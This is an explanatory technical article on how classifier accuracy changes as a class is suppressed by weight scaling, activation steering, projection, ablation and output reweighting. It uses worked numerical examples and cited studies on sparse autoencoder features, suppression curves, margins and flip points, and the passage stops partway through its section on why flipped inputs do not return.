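# How classifier accuracy responds as a class is suppressed more strongly

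## Classifiers, scores and suppression curves

Class suppression means deliberately altering a trained classifier so that it stops predicting one of its classes. A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using adjustable constants, called weights, learned from labelled examples. To stop a network from answering "church", an engineer can change some of the weights, alter the numbers the network computes along the way, or adjust the scores at the end, all without training a new network. The engineer can make any of these changes weaker or stronger, but accuracy on pictures of churches does not necessarily fall in proportion to the strength. Often it holds steady and then drops within a narrow range of strengths.

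Language models are classifiers too. Given some text, a language model picks the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary, so its classes are the tokens. Images are easier to start with because the list of classes is short and each test image has one right answer.

### From an image to a label

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) studies two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. Most of the images come from Imagenette, a collection with ten classes, including churches, golf balls and petrol pumps. ResNet-18 is a common network with 18 layers. It takes in an image as a grid of colour values, and each layer computes a new set of numbers, called activations, from the previous set. Near the end, an averaging step reduces them to a list of 512 activations, and the label depends on the image only through that list. The vision transformer cuts the image into patches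 and processes them as a sequence, and its corresponding list has 768 numbers.

The last step is a linear layer, which computes one score per class:

$$z_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j + b_i$$

Here $x_j$ is the $j$-th activation, $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects it to class $i$, and $b_i$ is the bias of that class, a constant. $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, a raw score that can be negative and has no upper limit. A positive activation raises the logit if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative.

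The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum over all $K$ classes:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

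Suppose a network with only three classes gives a photograph the logits 4 for church, 2 for golf ball and 1 for petrol pump. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the label is "church". If an edit lowers the church logit to 2.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the probabilities become about 55%, 33% and 12%, and the label is still "church". The probability of golf ball roughly triples even though its logit is the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The label switches abruptly to "golf ball" when the church logit falls below 2.

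Confidence is the probability that the classifier assigns to a class for one input. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) use the word only for the probability of the top class, and they warn that it can differ from accuracy. If confidence were calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 would be correct. In a 110-layer network they tested, average confidence was well above accuracy. A fall in confidence during a suppression experiment therefore does not translate directly into a change in the probability that the label is correct.

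### Accuracy, class by class

Overall accuracy is the share of all test inputs that receive the correct label. Per-class accuracy is the same share among the inputs of one class. Both can be calculated from the confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class (some authors swap the two). Each cell counts the inputs with that combination of true and predicted class, so correct predictions lie on the diagonal.

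The table below gives an invented example with 1,000 test images, before and after an edit that suppresses "church".

| True class | Predicted church | Predicted golf ball | Predicted petrol pump | Per-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church (50 images) | 46 → 0 | 1 → 12 | 3 → 38 | 92% → 0% |
| Golf ball (450 images) | 1 → 0 | 437 → 438 | 12 → 12 | 97.1% → 97.3% |
| Petrol pump (500 images) | 6 → 0 | 10 → 11 | 484 → 489 | 96.8% → 97.8% |

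Overall accuracy falls from 96.7% to 92.7%. The drop comes entirely from one class, which the network has lost outright, while accuracy on the others has improved a little. Before the edit, the network mislabelled seven images of golf balls and petrol pumps as churches. It can no longer make that mistake, and it now labels six of the seven correctly.

Churches are rare in this test set, which helps to hide the loss, but having many classes has the same effect even when all of them are equally common. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) point out in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that, with equal class sizes, the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the drops in the separate classes. One of their networks distinguished 365 kinds of place. If such a network lost one class entirely and kept the rest intact, its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.27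 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for noise. In one of their experiments, removing a single unit that responded to beds cut accuracy on youth hostels by 23%, while overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%.

### What it means to suppress a class

The target class is the class that an intervention is meant to suppress. The intervention succeeds if inputs of the target class receive some other label and accuracy on the remaining classes stays the same. Without the second condition, a network that labeled every picture "golf ball" would count as a success when the target class is "church". Any change in accuracy on the other classes is an off-target effect.

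The interventions fall into four families:

- Weight editing changes the network's constants, often those of the final linear layer, and the change stays in the model.
- Activation steering adds or subtracts a fixed direction in a layer's activations while the model runs, and leaves the weights alone.
- Ablation removes a unit or feature by setting it to zero or to another constant.
- Output reweighting scales the class probabilities after the model has computed them, or trains the model towards the scaled values.

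*Class unlearning* is a stricter goal than suppression. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) defines it as producing a model that behaves as if its training data had never contained the class. The natural standard of comparison is then a retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the target class. Under suppression, a network can stop answering "church" while its activations still carry plenty of information about churches.

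### Sparse autoencoders

Steering requires a direction to subtract, and a guided weight edit requires a way to identify which activations carry the evidence for churches. Single activations are often poor guides because one may respond to several unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that converts activations into more usable features. Its encoder turns each list of activations into a list of features, usually a much longer one, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from those features. Training penalizes both rebuilding errors and the total size of the feature values, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with only a few active features. Each feature corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of activations, which a researcher can weaken or remove in the original network. Training doesn't specify what the features should mean,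 so people name them afterwards by looking at the inputs on which each feature is most active. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, expanded 768 activations into 8,192 features and found one that responded mainly to the windows of airliners and another to the struts between the wings of biplanes.

To find a feature for a class, Flovik averages each feature over the images of that class and picks the one whose average has the largest absolute value. For churches, this gives a "church" feature, and the intervention then works on its direction.

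Some ordinary neurons can also serve this purpose. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that certain neurons in language models give a description as sparse as sparse autoencoder features do. Autoencoder training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but it doesn't guarantee that a feature plays any part in the original model's computation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), treats that as a separate question.

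### Testing whether a model relies on a feature

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, suppress features mainly to find out whether the network uses them. A feature that is active on every picture of a church is correlated with churches, but the network might recognise churches by other means. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort evidence by the kind of question it can answer. Observation shows whether a feature and an output occur together, but only an intervention shows whether changing the feature changes the output.

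Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, took an image that a classifier labelled "blue jay" and reduced a feature that seemed to represent blue feathers. The label changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage, as the name "blue feathers" would suggest. But removing a feature does not always have the effect its name suggests. Sharma removed eight readable aircraft features one at a time, and no predicted label changed.

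The first result suggests that the network relies on the feature and the second suggests that it does not, but neither is proof. For the first inference, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) claims only that ablation suggests a feature is necessary on the inputs tested, and that steering suggests it is sufficient in a particular context. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe how both inferences can be wrong. A network with several routes to the same answer may use a feature and still reach that answer after the feature is ablated. An edit can also change the answer by activating a dormant pathway, which reveals little about how the unedited network works.

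A single ablation also gives only one result per feature. Two classes may both disappear when their main features are removed, even if one would disappear after a slight weakening of its feature and the other only after a drastic one. A researcher has to vary the suppression strength to see that difference, and Flovik uses the result to measure how heavily each class depends on its dominant feature.

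### How to make a suppression curve

A suppression curve plots per-class accuracy against intervention strength, which sets how much the weights, activations or outputs are changed. The researcher fixes the target class, the test images and the kind of intervention, then chooses a series of strengths that begins at zero. At each strength, the researcher applies the intervention to the original network, not the version modified in the previous step, runs all the test images through it and fills in a confusion matrix. The diagonal gives the accuracy for each class. Plotting these accuracies against strength produces a curve for the target class and for every other class.

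The curves for the other classes belong in the same plot. The intervention is selective if they stay high while the target curve falls, but if all the curves fall together, the network is breaking down. A second plot, made from the target row of each confusion matrix, shows which labels the target images receive as the strength rises. Flovik draws both plots. To check that the shape does not depend on a single run, Flovik also repeats the sweep for churches with ten autoencoders that differ only in their random starting points and the order of the training data.

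An autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly, so replacing the original activations with rebuilt ones may shift accuracy before any suppression has begun. The curve then mixes the effect of the rebuilding error with the effect of suppression. Stevens and colleagues avoid this by computing the error first and adding it back after the edit. At strength zero the network then receives exactly its original activations, and any change in accuracy at higher strengths comes from the change to the feature.

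Flovik's accuracy curve for churches stays nearly level as the strength increases and then drops steeply, while the other classes keep most of their accuracy. The drop is abrupt even though the intervention grows smoothly, partly because accuracy depends only on the predicted label, which doesn't change until a competing class overtakes the target. The photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1, for example, kept its label despite a large loss of confidence. This explains a sudden change in one image, but not why hundreds of different images would change at similar strengths, and only measurement can establish whether they do.

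After the church logit has collapsed, the classifier still assigns a label to every church image, so those predictions move to other classes. If the intervention lowers only the church logit, the probabilities of the remaining classes keep their proportions. In the example, golf ball ends up with 73% and petrol pump with 27%. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) uses this proportional split as the target when training a model to forget a class. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that the split is biased, because a model that had never encountered the class would favour the classes most similar to it. Edits to weights and activations can also shift the other logits, in which case the outcome may not follow either rule.

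## What intervention strength measures

Intervention strength, the horizontal axis of a suppression curve, has no natural scale. A strength of 2 can mean that an engineer has shrunk a set of weights, pushed the activations some distance along a direction, or removed two units. If the intervention acts on the last layer, the exact change in the logits can be calculated from that layer's equation. This calculation shows which classes the intervention affects and whether the change is the same for every image.

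### Output reweighting

Output reweighting needs only the finished probabilities. It multiplies the probability of the target class $t$ by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, then divides all the probabilities by their new sum so that they add up to one again:

$$p_t' = \frac{\lambda\, p_t}{1 - p_t + \lambda\, p_t}, \qquad p_i' = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_t + \lambda\, p_t} \quad (i \neq t)$$

A smaller $\lambda$ means stronger suppression. Softmax makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its logit, and $\lambda e^{z_t} = e^{z_t + \ln \lambda}$. Multiplying the target probability by $\lambda$ is therefore the same as adding $\ln \lambda$, a negative number, to the target logit and leaving the other logits unchanged.

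*Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) derives the same identity for the case where each class has its own correction. Lowering the church logit by 2 has the same effect as raising all the others by 2, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

The photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1 for church, golf ball and petrol pump loses its church label once the church logit has fallen by 2, which corresponds to $\lambda = e^{-2} \approx 0.135$. Church and golf ball are then tied at 42% each.

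Language models offer the same control over tokens. OpenAI's API accepts a "logit bias" between −100 and 100 for any token and adds it to that token's logit before the model picks the next token. A bias of −1 multiplies the token's odds by 0.37. That takes a token from 84% to 67%, or from 1% to about 0.4%, so the same bias changes a token's probability by different amounts depending on the prompt. A bias of −100 multiplies the odds by about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, which effectively bans the token.

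Unlike the other scales, the factor $\lambda$ can also be read as a change in how common the class is between training and use. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) explains that a classifier can correct for such a change by adding the logarithm of each class's new share to its logit and subtracting the logarithm of its old share. Suppose churches made up 10% of the training images but make up only 1% of the images in use. Their odds fall from 1:9 to 1:99, so $\lambda$ is 1/11 and the church logit drops by 2.4 relative to the others. The correction assumes that churches look the same in both sets. In the limit $\lambda = 0$, the target class has zero probability for every input, which leaves the proportional split from the previous section.

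### Weight scaling

Flovik's method changes the weights of the final linear layer. Once the autoencoder has supplied a "church" feature, the feature's column in the decoder gives one number $c_j$ for each activation $j$: how much the rebuilt activation changes when the feature rises by one. The edit is

$$w_{ij}' = w_{ij} \cdot \max(0,\; 1 - \alpha\, |c_j|)$$

where $\alpha \geq 0$ is the strength. Weights on activations that contribute heavily to the feature shrink quickly, and the maximum stops them at zero so that they never change sign. The biases stay as they were.

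The factor $\max(0, 1 - \alpha|c_j|)$, which can be written $g_j$ for short, contains no $i$. It is the same for every class. Putting the new weights into the equation for the logit gives

$$z_i' = \sum_j w_{ij}\, g_j\, x_j + b_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,(g_j x_j) + b_i$$

The right side of the equation has the original weights and smaller activations. Because the equation applies the edit to every row of the weight matrix, the edit is equivalent to turning down activation $j$ for all classes at once. The class "church" affects only the choice of feature. The network keeps its accuracy on golf balls and petrol pumps to the extent that it recognises them by other activations, which the formula does not guarantee. Applying the factor only to the church row would change the church logit alone, but that would be a different intervention.

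A small invented network shows the effect. It has three activations and no biases, and it produces the logits of the photograph above.

| | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for this photograph | 2 | 2 | 1 | |
| Weights for church | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Weights for golf ball | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| Weights for petrol pump | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
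| Decoder entries of the "church" feature | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | |

At first, each unit of $\alpha$ lowers the church logit by 1.6 and the golf ball logit by 0.35. The gap between them starts at 2 and closes by 1.25 per unit, so the label flips at $\alpha = 1.6$. By then the golf ball logit has dropped from 2 to 1.44. Had it stayed at 2, the label would have flipped earlier, at $\alpha = 1.25$.

Activation 1 reaches zero at $\alpha = 2$, and activation 2 at $\alpha = 5$. Above $\alpha = 5$ the logits stay at 0.5, 1 and 0.5, because only activation 3 is left and its decoder entry is zero. In general, activation $j$ reaches zero at $\alpha = 1/|c_j|$, so at very large $\alpha$ the label depends only on the biases and the activations with zero decoder entries. A trained decoder will seldom contain an entry of exactly zero. If it contains none, a large enough $\alpha$ sets every activation to zero,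 and the network assigns every image to the class with the largest bias. Experiments normally use much smaller values of $\alpha$, at which activations with small entries have barely changed.

### Steering

Activation steering subtracts a multiple $\beta$ of a fixed direction $d$ from the activations. For a linear last layer that reads those activations directly, the result is short:

$$z_i' = w_i \cdot (x - \beta d) + b_i = z_i - \beta\,(w_i \cdot d)$$

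Here $w_i$ is the row of weights for class $i$, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The last term does not contain the activations $x$, so a given logit moves by the same amount for every input image, though that amount can differ between logits.

Flovik also tested this method, using the decoder column of the chosen feature as the direction, with its sign set to weaken the feature. With the "church" column of the invented network, each unit of $\beta$ lowers the church logit by 0.8, golf ball by 0.175 and petrol pump by 0.05. The photograph's predicted class changes at $\beta = 3.2$.

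Because the shift is constant, steering at the last layer is equivalent to changing the biases. *Why Steering Works* (2026) uses this equivalence to describe both methods in the same terms, where ordinary weight edits change both the weights and the bias of a layer, and steering changes only the bias. Last-layer steering therefore also reweights the outputs, with a separate factor $e^{-\beta (w_i \cdot d)}$ for each class. At $\beta = 3.2$ the factors for the photograph are 0.08 for church, 0.57 for golf ball and 0.85 for petrol pump.

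$\beta$ has no upper limit. As it grows, the class with the lowest $w_i \cdot d$ eventually has the highest logit on every image. Language models usually behave a little differently because they rescale the activations to a standard size (normalisation) before computing the logits. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that the logits of such a model approach fixed values as the strength grows. The steering direction then outweighs everything else, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. Because of the normalisation, the simple formula is exact only for steering applied after it.

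When the shift is applied further from the output, the layers in between transform it nonlinearly, so its effect on the logits varies by input. The correspondence between editing weights and shifting activations is also weaker there. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) establishes this correspondence only to first order, meaning for small changes, and warns that it may not hold for large ones, which suppression curves also include.

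Researchers can also deliberately make steering depend on the input. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) trained a gate that outputs a number $h$ between 0 and 1 for each token, according to how much its activations resemble examples of the unwanted behaviour. The model then mixes $1-h$ parts original activation with $h$ parts steered activation. The overall strength is still one number, but the model steers some tokens more than others.

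### Projection

Steering subtracts the same amount from an image full of church-like evidence as from an image with none. Projection first measures how much of the direction is present and removes some fraction $s$ of that. With $\hat d$ for the direction rescaled to length one,

$$x' = x - s\,(x \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d, \qquad z_i' = z_i - s\,(x \cdot \hat d)(w_i \cdot \hat d)$$

At $s = 1$ the activations have no component left along $\hat d$. Projecting again changes nothing, and no calculation can recover the removed component. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) builds its erasure method on these two properties of a complete projection. A value of $s$ above 1 would reverse the component's sign instead of removing it.

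In the invented network, the photograph's predicted class changes at $s = 0.66$. Removing the whole component ($s = 1$) lowers the church logit from 4 to 0.14 and has the same effect on this image as steering with $\beta = 4.83$. On an image with half as much of the direction, $\beta = 4.83$ would make the component negative, while $s = 1$ would still reduce it to zero.

Even removing a direction completely may not eliminate a class or behaviour, because it may depend on more than one direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction from all 80 layers of a language model, since later layers can restore the component if it is removed at only one layer. The behaviour became rarer but still appeared in 9 responses in one run and 5 in another. *Deep Unlearning* (2023), which applies projection to class forgetting, uses many directions. It estimates one set from images of the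 class to be forgotten and another from images of the remaining classes, scales each direction by how much of the variation it explains, removes what the two sets share, and treats the rest as specific to the target class. Strength is then a list of fractions, one per direction.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cautions that projection can also disturb concepts that nobody meant to erase. Under the formula, if the direction for "tower" is not at right angles to the direction for "church", removing one also removes part of the other.

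### Ablation

Ablation has a strength that comes in whole numbers: how many units the researcher has removed. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a set of gates, one for each component of the network, that are either 1 or 0. A gate of 0 blocks the component's output and leaves its weights alone. If $S$ is the set of removed activations in the last list and $r_j$ is the value that replaces activation $j$, then

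$$z_i' = z_i - \sum_{j \in S} w_{ij}\,(x_j - r_j)$$

Removing a component from an earlier layer deletes its term from this sum and also changes every later component that used its output.

The number of units removed means little unless the order of removal is also known. If the replacement value is zero, removing activation 1 from the invented network flips the label immediately. If activation 2 is removed first, the label doesn't change yet. It can flip at the second removal, but if activation 3 is the second one removed, church still leads by 3 to 0.5. Real networks show the same dependence. In *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), removing 13 particular components from a small language model changed the predicted token, whereas removing 13 random ones did not.

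The replacement value matters just as much. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state. A unit whose output normally hovers around 5 sends the rest of the network a very unusual signal when it sends 0. Three alternatives are common:

- Mean ablation uses the unit's average over a set of reference inputs.
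- Resample ablation uses the value that the unit takes on some other input.
- Optimal ablation uses whichever constant damages the model's performance least.

Suppose activation 1 averages 0.8 over all images. Replacing its value of 2 with 0.8 leaves church ahead of golf ball, 2.2 to 1.7, whereas replacing it with zero put golf ball ahead. With resampling, the result depends on which image the new value comes from. A value of 2 from another church image changes nothing, while a value of 0.1 from a golf ball image flips the label.

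*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation disturb the network less than zero ablation because they delete only what varies across the reference inputs and keep what is constant. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation harsher in practice, since a cut-down model had to keep more of its components to perform well. Mean ablation has its own problems. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computed a separate mean for each position in a text and found that only the longest prompt reached the last position. The mean there was that prompt's own activation, so the ablation removed nothing from it.

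### Why the numbers do not convert

This table compares the five interventions when applied at the last layer. Its final column gives the strength at which the classifier's label for the same photograph changes from "church" to "golf ball".

| Intervention | Strength | Bounded? | Change in logit $i$ | Depends on the input? | Logits that move | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output reweighting | factor $\lambda$, from 1 down to 0 | $\lambda$ yes, $\ln\lambda$ no | $\ln\lambda$ for the target, 0 for the rest | No | Target only | $\lambda = 0.135$ |
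| Weight scaling | $\alpha \geq 0$ | No, but the effect stops growing | $-\sum_j w_{ij}(1-g_j)x_j$ | Yes | All classes with weight on the shrunken activations | $\alpha = 1.6$ |
| Steering | $\beta \geq 0$ | No | $-\beta\,(w_i \cdot d)$ | No | All classes with $w_i \cdot d \neq 0$ | $\beta = 3.2$ |
| Projection | fraction $s$, from 0 to 1 | Yes | $-s\,(x\cdot\hat d)(w_i\cdot\hat d)$ | Yes | All classes with $w_i \cdot \hat d \neq 0$ | $s = 0.66$ |
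| Ablation | number of units removed | Yes, by the number of units | $-\sum_{j \in S} w_{ij}(x_j - r_j)$ | Yes | All classes with weight on the removed units | 1 or 2 in most orders, with zeros |

A conversion that works for this photograph, such as $\beta = 2\alpha$, can fail for another. Consider an image with every activation twice as large, so that its logits are 8, 4 and 2. Weight scaling still flips the prediction at $\alpha = 1.6$ and projection still flips it at $s = 0.66$, because the amount each removes is proportional to the activations. Steering needs $\beta = 6.4$, and the reweighting factor has to drop to 0.018. The two kinds of intervention can therefore produce curves of different shapes from the same network and images.

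Even within one method, the same strength value can have different effects. Weight scaling depends only on the product of $\alpha$ and $|c_j|$, and Flovik's autoencoder does not limit the length of its decoder columns. An autoencoder with decoder entries twice as large and feature values half as large would reconstruct the activations equally well, but the photograph would flip at $\alpha = 0.8$.

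Steering has the same problem with the length of $d$, and a second one with the size of the activations it changes. In language models, steering usually acts on the residual stream, the activations that each layer reads and adds to. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that researchers conventionally report raw coefficients, although the stream's norm (its length as a vector) grows with model size. The norm can also change sharply within one model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured a norm of about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. That experiment scaled the push by the norm, so the same set of coefficients pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24, and the output became incoherent.

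The usual remedy is to rescale the direction to length one and express strength as a fraction of the activation norm. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports such a ratio next to the raw coefficient. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) sets the strength from the norm of each token's own activation, so the size of the push depends on the input. These ratios make the sizes of two interventions comparable but not their effects, because the change in a logit depends on $w_i \cdot d$. Even a large push leaves every probability unchanged if the last layer weighs its direction equally for all classes.

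### Potency and efficacy

Pharmacologists compare drugs by two properties of their dose–response curves, potency and efficacy. Potency is how small a dose produces a given effect, and efficacy is the largest effect that any dose can produce. According to the *potency* entry from IUPAC, the international chemists' union, potency is comparative, and two equally potent drugs can differ in efficacy. On a suppression curve, potency corresponds to how little suppression is needed to lower accuracy by a given amount, and efficacy to the largest drop in accuracy at any strength.

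Suppose two hypothetical classes both start at 96% accuracy. The first drops to 60% around a strength of 1 and stays there, while the second stays at 96% until a strength of 3 and then drops to zero. An experimenter who tests only at strength 2 will conclude that the first class is easier to suppress, and one who tests only at strength 5 will conclude the opposite.

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) found this in real measurements. The study compared the strength of steering in language models during ordinary chat and while they worked as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. As the dose varied, the effect in agents ranged from 0.07 to 1.1 times the effect in chat for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 10 times down to 0.8 times for one behaviour of Qwen2.5-7B. In all five cases that Pinto could score this way, steering looked stronger in agents at some doses and weaker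 at others.

Pinto therefore compared the midpoints of whole curves. Absolute shifts in the midpoint are hard to compare across models, since the highest dose tested was 13 for one model and 4,096 for another. Moving from chat to agents lowered the midpoint by 886 for Gemma-3-12B and by only 12 for Qwen2.5-7B, but the proportional shifts were nearly identical. The midpoint in agents was 62% of that in chat for Gemma and 63% for Qwen.

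Arithmetic alone partly determines how effectively each method can suppress a class. Output reweighting can always bring accuracy on the target class to zero, because $\ln\lambda$ falls without limit and the target's lead on any image is finite. Last-layer steering can too, as long as at least one other class has a lower $w_i \cdot d$ than the target. Projection stops at $s = 1$, so if church still has the highest logit on 30% of the church images there, the curve ends at 30%. Weight scaling has a similar floor, set by the activations it has not yet erased, and Flovik saw some curves level off above zero.

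The half-accuracy point, the strength at which accuracy on the target class reaches 50%, measures potency only if the intervention has enough efficacy to lower accuracy that far. A curve that levels off at 60% never reaches it. That curve still has a midpoint between its starting and final accuracy, at 78% in the two-class example, but the strength at which it reaches this midpoint doesn't show how much accuracy remains once the curve levels off.

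## Margins and flip points: why accuracy holds and then falls

Two classes can share a half-accuracy point and still lose their accuracy very differently, one within a narrow range of strengths and the other over most of the axis. The usual explanation for a narrow fall starts from single inputs and has five steps:

1. A classifier gives an input the target label for as long as the target logit is higher than every other logit.
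2. The logits change continuously as the intervention gets stronger.
3. An input that starts out correct and ends up wrong therefore has a flip point, a strength at which another logit draws level with the target's.
4. If no input ever flips back, accuracy on the initially correct inputs at any strength is the share whose flip point lies higher.
5. Few flip points lie near zero, and most lie close together.

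If all five steps hold, accuracy stays level and then drops. Step 1 is how classifiers choose labels. Step 2 is true of every intervention described so far except ablation, which can only be increased in whole units. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 4 depends on a condition that is provable for some interventions and false for others.

Step 5 is an empirical claim about a particular network and class. If the flip points of a class were spread evenly between 0 and 12, accuracy would decline in a straight line from 100% to 0%. Each image's label would still change abruptly, but the curve would have no plateau or sudden drop.

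### The flip point of one input

The margin of an input is the logit of its correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. It is positive when the classifier labels the input correctly and negative when the classifier gets it wrong. To find the flip point, we need the target class's lead over each other class separately, because the class that starts closest is not always the first to catch up.

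Under steering at the last layer, the logit of class $i$ falls by $a_i = w_i \cdot d$ for each unit of strength $\beta$. The lead of target $t$ over rival $k$ is then

$$(z_t - z_k) - \beta\,(a_t - a_k)$$

It shrinks only if $a_t > a_k$, and in that case it reaches zero at the starting lead divided by the rate of shrinking. The flip point is the smallest such value over all rivals:

$$\beta^* = \min_{k:\; a_k < a_t} \frac{z_t - z_k}{a_t - a_k}$$

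In the photograph from the invented network, church's logit is 2 above golf ball's and 3 above petrol pump's. Each unit of steering shrinks these leads by 0.625 and 0.75 respectively, so golf ball would catch church at 3.2 and petrol pump would at 4. The flip point is the smaller value, 3.2. If petrol pump's logit had started at 1.7 instead of 1, petrol pump would have caught church first, at 3.07, even though it started further behind than golf ball.

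The church logit is still 1.44 when the classifier's prediction switches to another class. The flip point is therefore a different quantity from Flovik's critical suppression threshold, which depends only on the target logit.

Output reweighting changes only the target logit, which falls by exactly one for each unit of $-\ln\lambda$, so the flip point equals the margin. The suppression curve therefore follows directly from the unedited network's margins, without a sweep. Projection is also linear in its strength $s$ and has a formula of the same form, though some inputs may not flip before $s$ reaches 1. Weight scaling is linear only until the first activation reaches zero. For interventions on earlier layers, researchers generally have to find the flip point by trying different strengths.

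*DeepFool* (2015) studies a quantity closely related to the flip point, the smallest change in any direction that alters a classifier's label. For a classifier with a single linear layer, the inputs that share a label fill a convex polyhedron, a flat-sided region without dents. On each face, that label's score ties with the score of another label, and the smallest change leads straight to the nearest face. Steering follows a direction chosen in advance, so it may leave the region through a more distant face. If the steering direction has length one, the flip point is at least the distance to the nearest face.

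### Confidence moves before the label

With two classes, the confidence in the correct class is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin. For example, an input might start with a margin of 6 and lose 1 per unit of suppression strength.

| Strength | Margin | Confidence in the correct class | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.998 | Correct |
| 4 | 2 | 0.88 | Correct |
| 6 | 0 | 0.50 | Tie |
| 7 | −1 | 0.27 | Wrong |

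Confidence falls well before the label changes, but it also changes little at first. Halving the margin from 6 to 3 only lowers confidence from 0.998 to 0.953, because softmax barely responds when one class is far ahead. Sharma observed this in real images, where blurring one small patch of an aircraft photograph cut the margin by 0.62 on average but the probability of the correct class by only 0.02. The margin is therefore the better early signal, since an intervention may have removed much of the target's lead even when confidence hasn't changed.

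How early confidence drops before a flip also depends on the scale of the logits. If every logit were ten times as large, the input would start with a margin of 60 and lose 10 per unit of strength. It would still flip at a strength of 6, because the factor of ten cancels when the margin is divided by the rate of loss, but its confidence at a strength of 5 would be 0.99995. Two networks can therefore have identical accuracy curves and very different confidence curves.

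### From one input to a whole class

Step 4 implies that the accuracy curve for initially correct inputs is one minus the cumulative distribution of their flip points. Its steepness at any strength is the density of flip points there, so the curve is steep where many images flip at about the same strength and flat where none do. Accuracy on these inputs can't fall below the fraction that never flip.

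In the next table, the flip points of a class are assumed to follow a normal distribution centred on 6. The two columns differ only in standard deviation.

| Strength | Accuracy, standard deviation 0.5 | Accuracy, standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | over 99.9% | 93% |
| 5 | 98% | 69% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 2% | 31% |
| 9 | under 0.1% | 7% |

Both classes have a half-accuracy point at a suppression strength of 6, where the first loses 80 percentage points of accuracy per unit of strength and the second loses 20. Only the first class's accuracy holds steady over a long range of strengths and then drops sharply.

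A class can also contain distinct groups. Suppose half the church images show steeples and flip near 3, while the other half show stained glass and flip near 9. Accuracy then falls in two steps with a plateau at 50% between them, and the half-accuracy point could lie almost anywhere on the plateau. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends looking at such groups within a test set separately, because an average can hide simpler patterns.

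The spread of flip points depends on both the images' margins and how fast the images lose them. If every image loses margin at the same rate, the flip points are as spread out as the margins. If images with large margins also lose them faster, the flip points move closer together. In an extreme case, the photograph and its copy with doubled activations flip at the same point under weight scaling but at widely separated points under steering. If a class's images differed only in the scale of their activations, its accuracy would drop all at once under weight scaling and gradually under steering.

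Sharma's measurements show how much the starting margins matter. For each of eight features, Sharma compared several ways of removing the evidence, using the 50 image patches on which the feature was most active. The table gives averages over the eight features.

| Intervention | Average loss of margin | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the feature to zero everywhere in the image | 0.11 | 0% |
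| Blurring the patch | 0.62 | 1.5% |
| Blurring the patch and its neighbours | 4.9 | 22% |
| Blurring a random region of that larger size | 1.1 | 4.5% |

The pattern fits a plateau, where small losses of margin change almost no labels. But the average loss does not reliably predict how many labels flip. For a feature that responds mainly to flap track fairings, the housings under an aircraft's wings, the larger blur reduced the margin by an average of 6.3 units and changed 54% of predictions. For a feature that responds to the landing gear of the Boeing 737, it reduced the margin by 5.7 units but changed only 4%. Most of the 737 images must have started with more margin than the blur removed. Sharma chose the eight features by hand and tested only two blur sizes, so the results support the mechanism but do not show how sharply accuracy would fall for any class.

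### Why a flipped input does not return

Step 4 assumes that inputs never flip back. Under linear steering at the last layer, this is provable.

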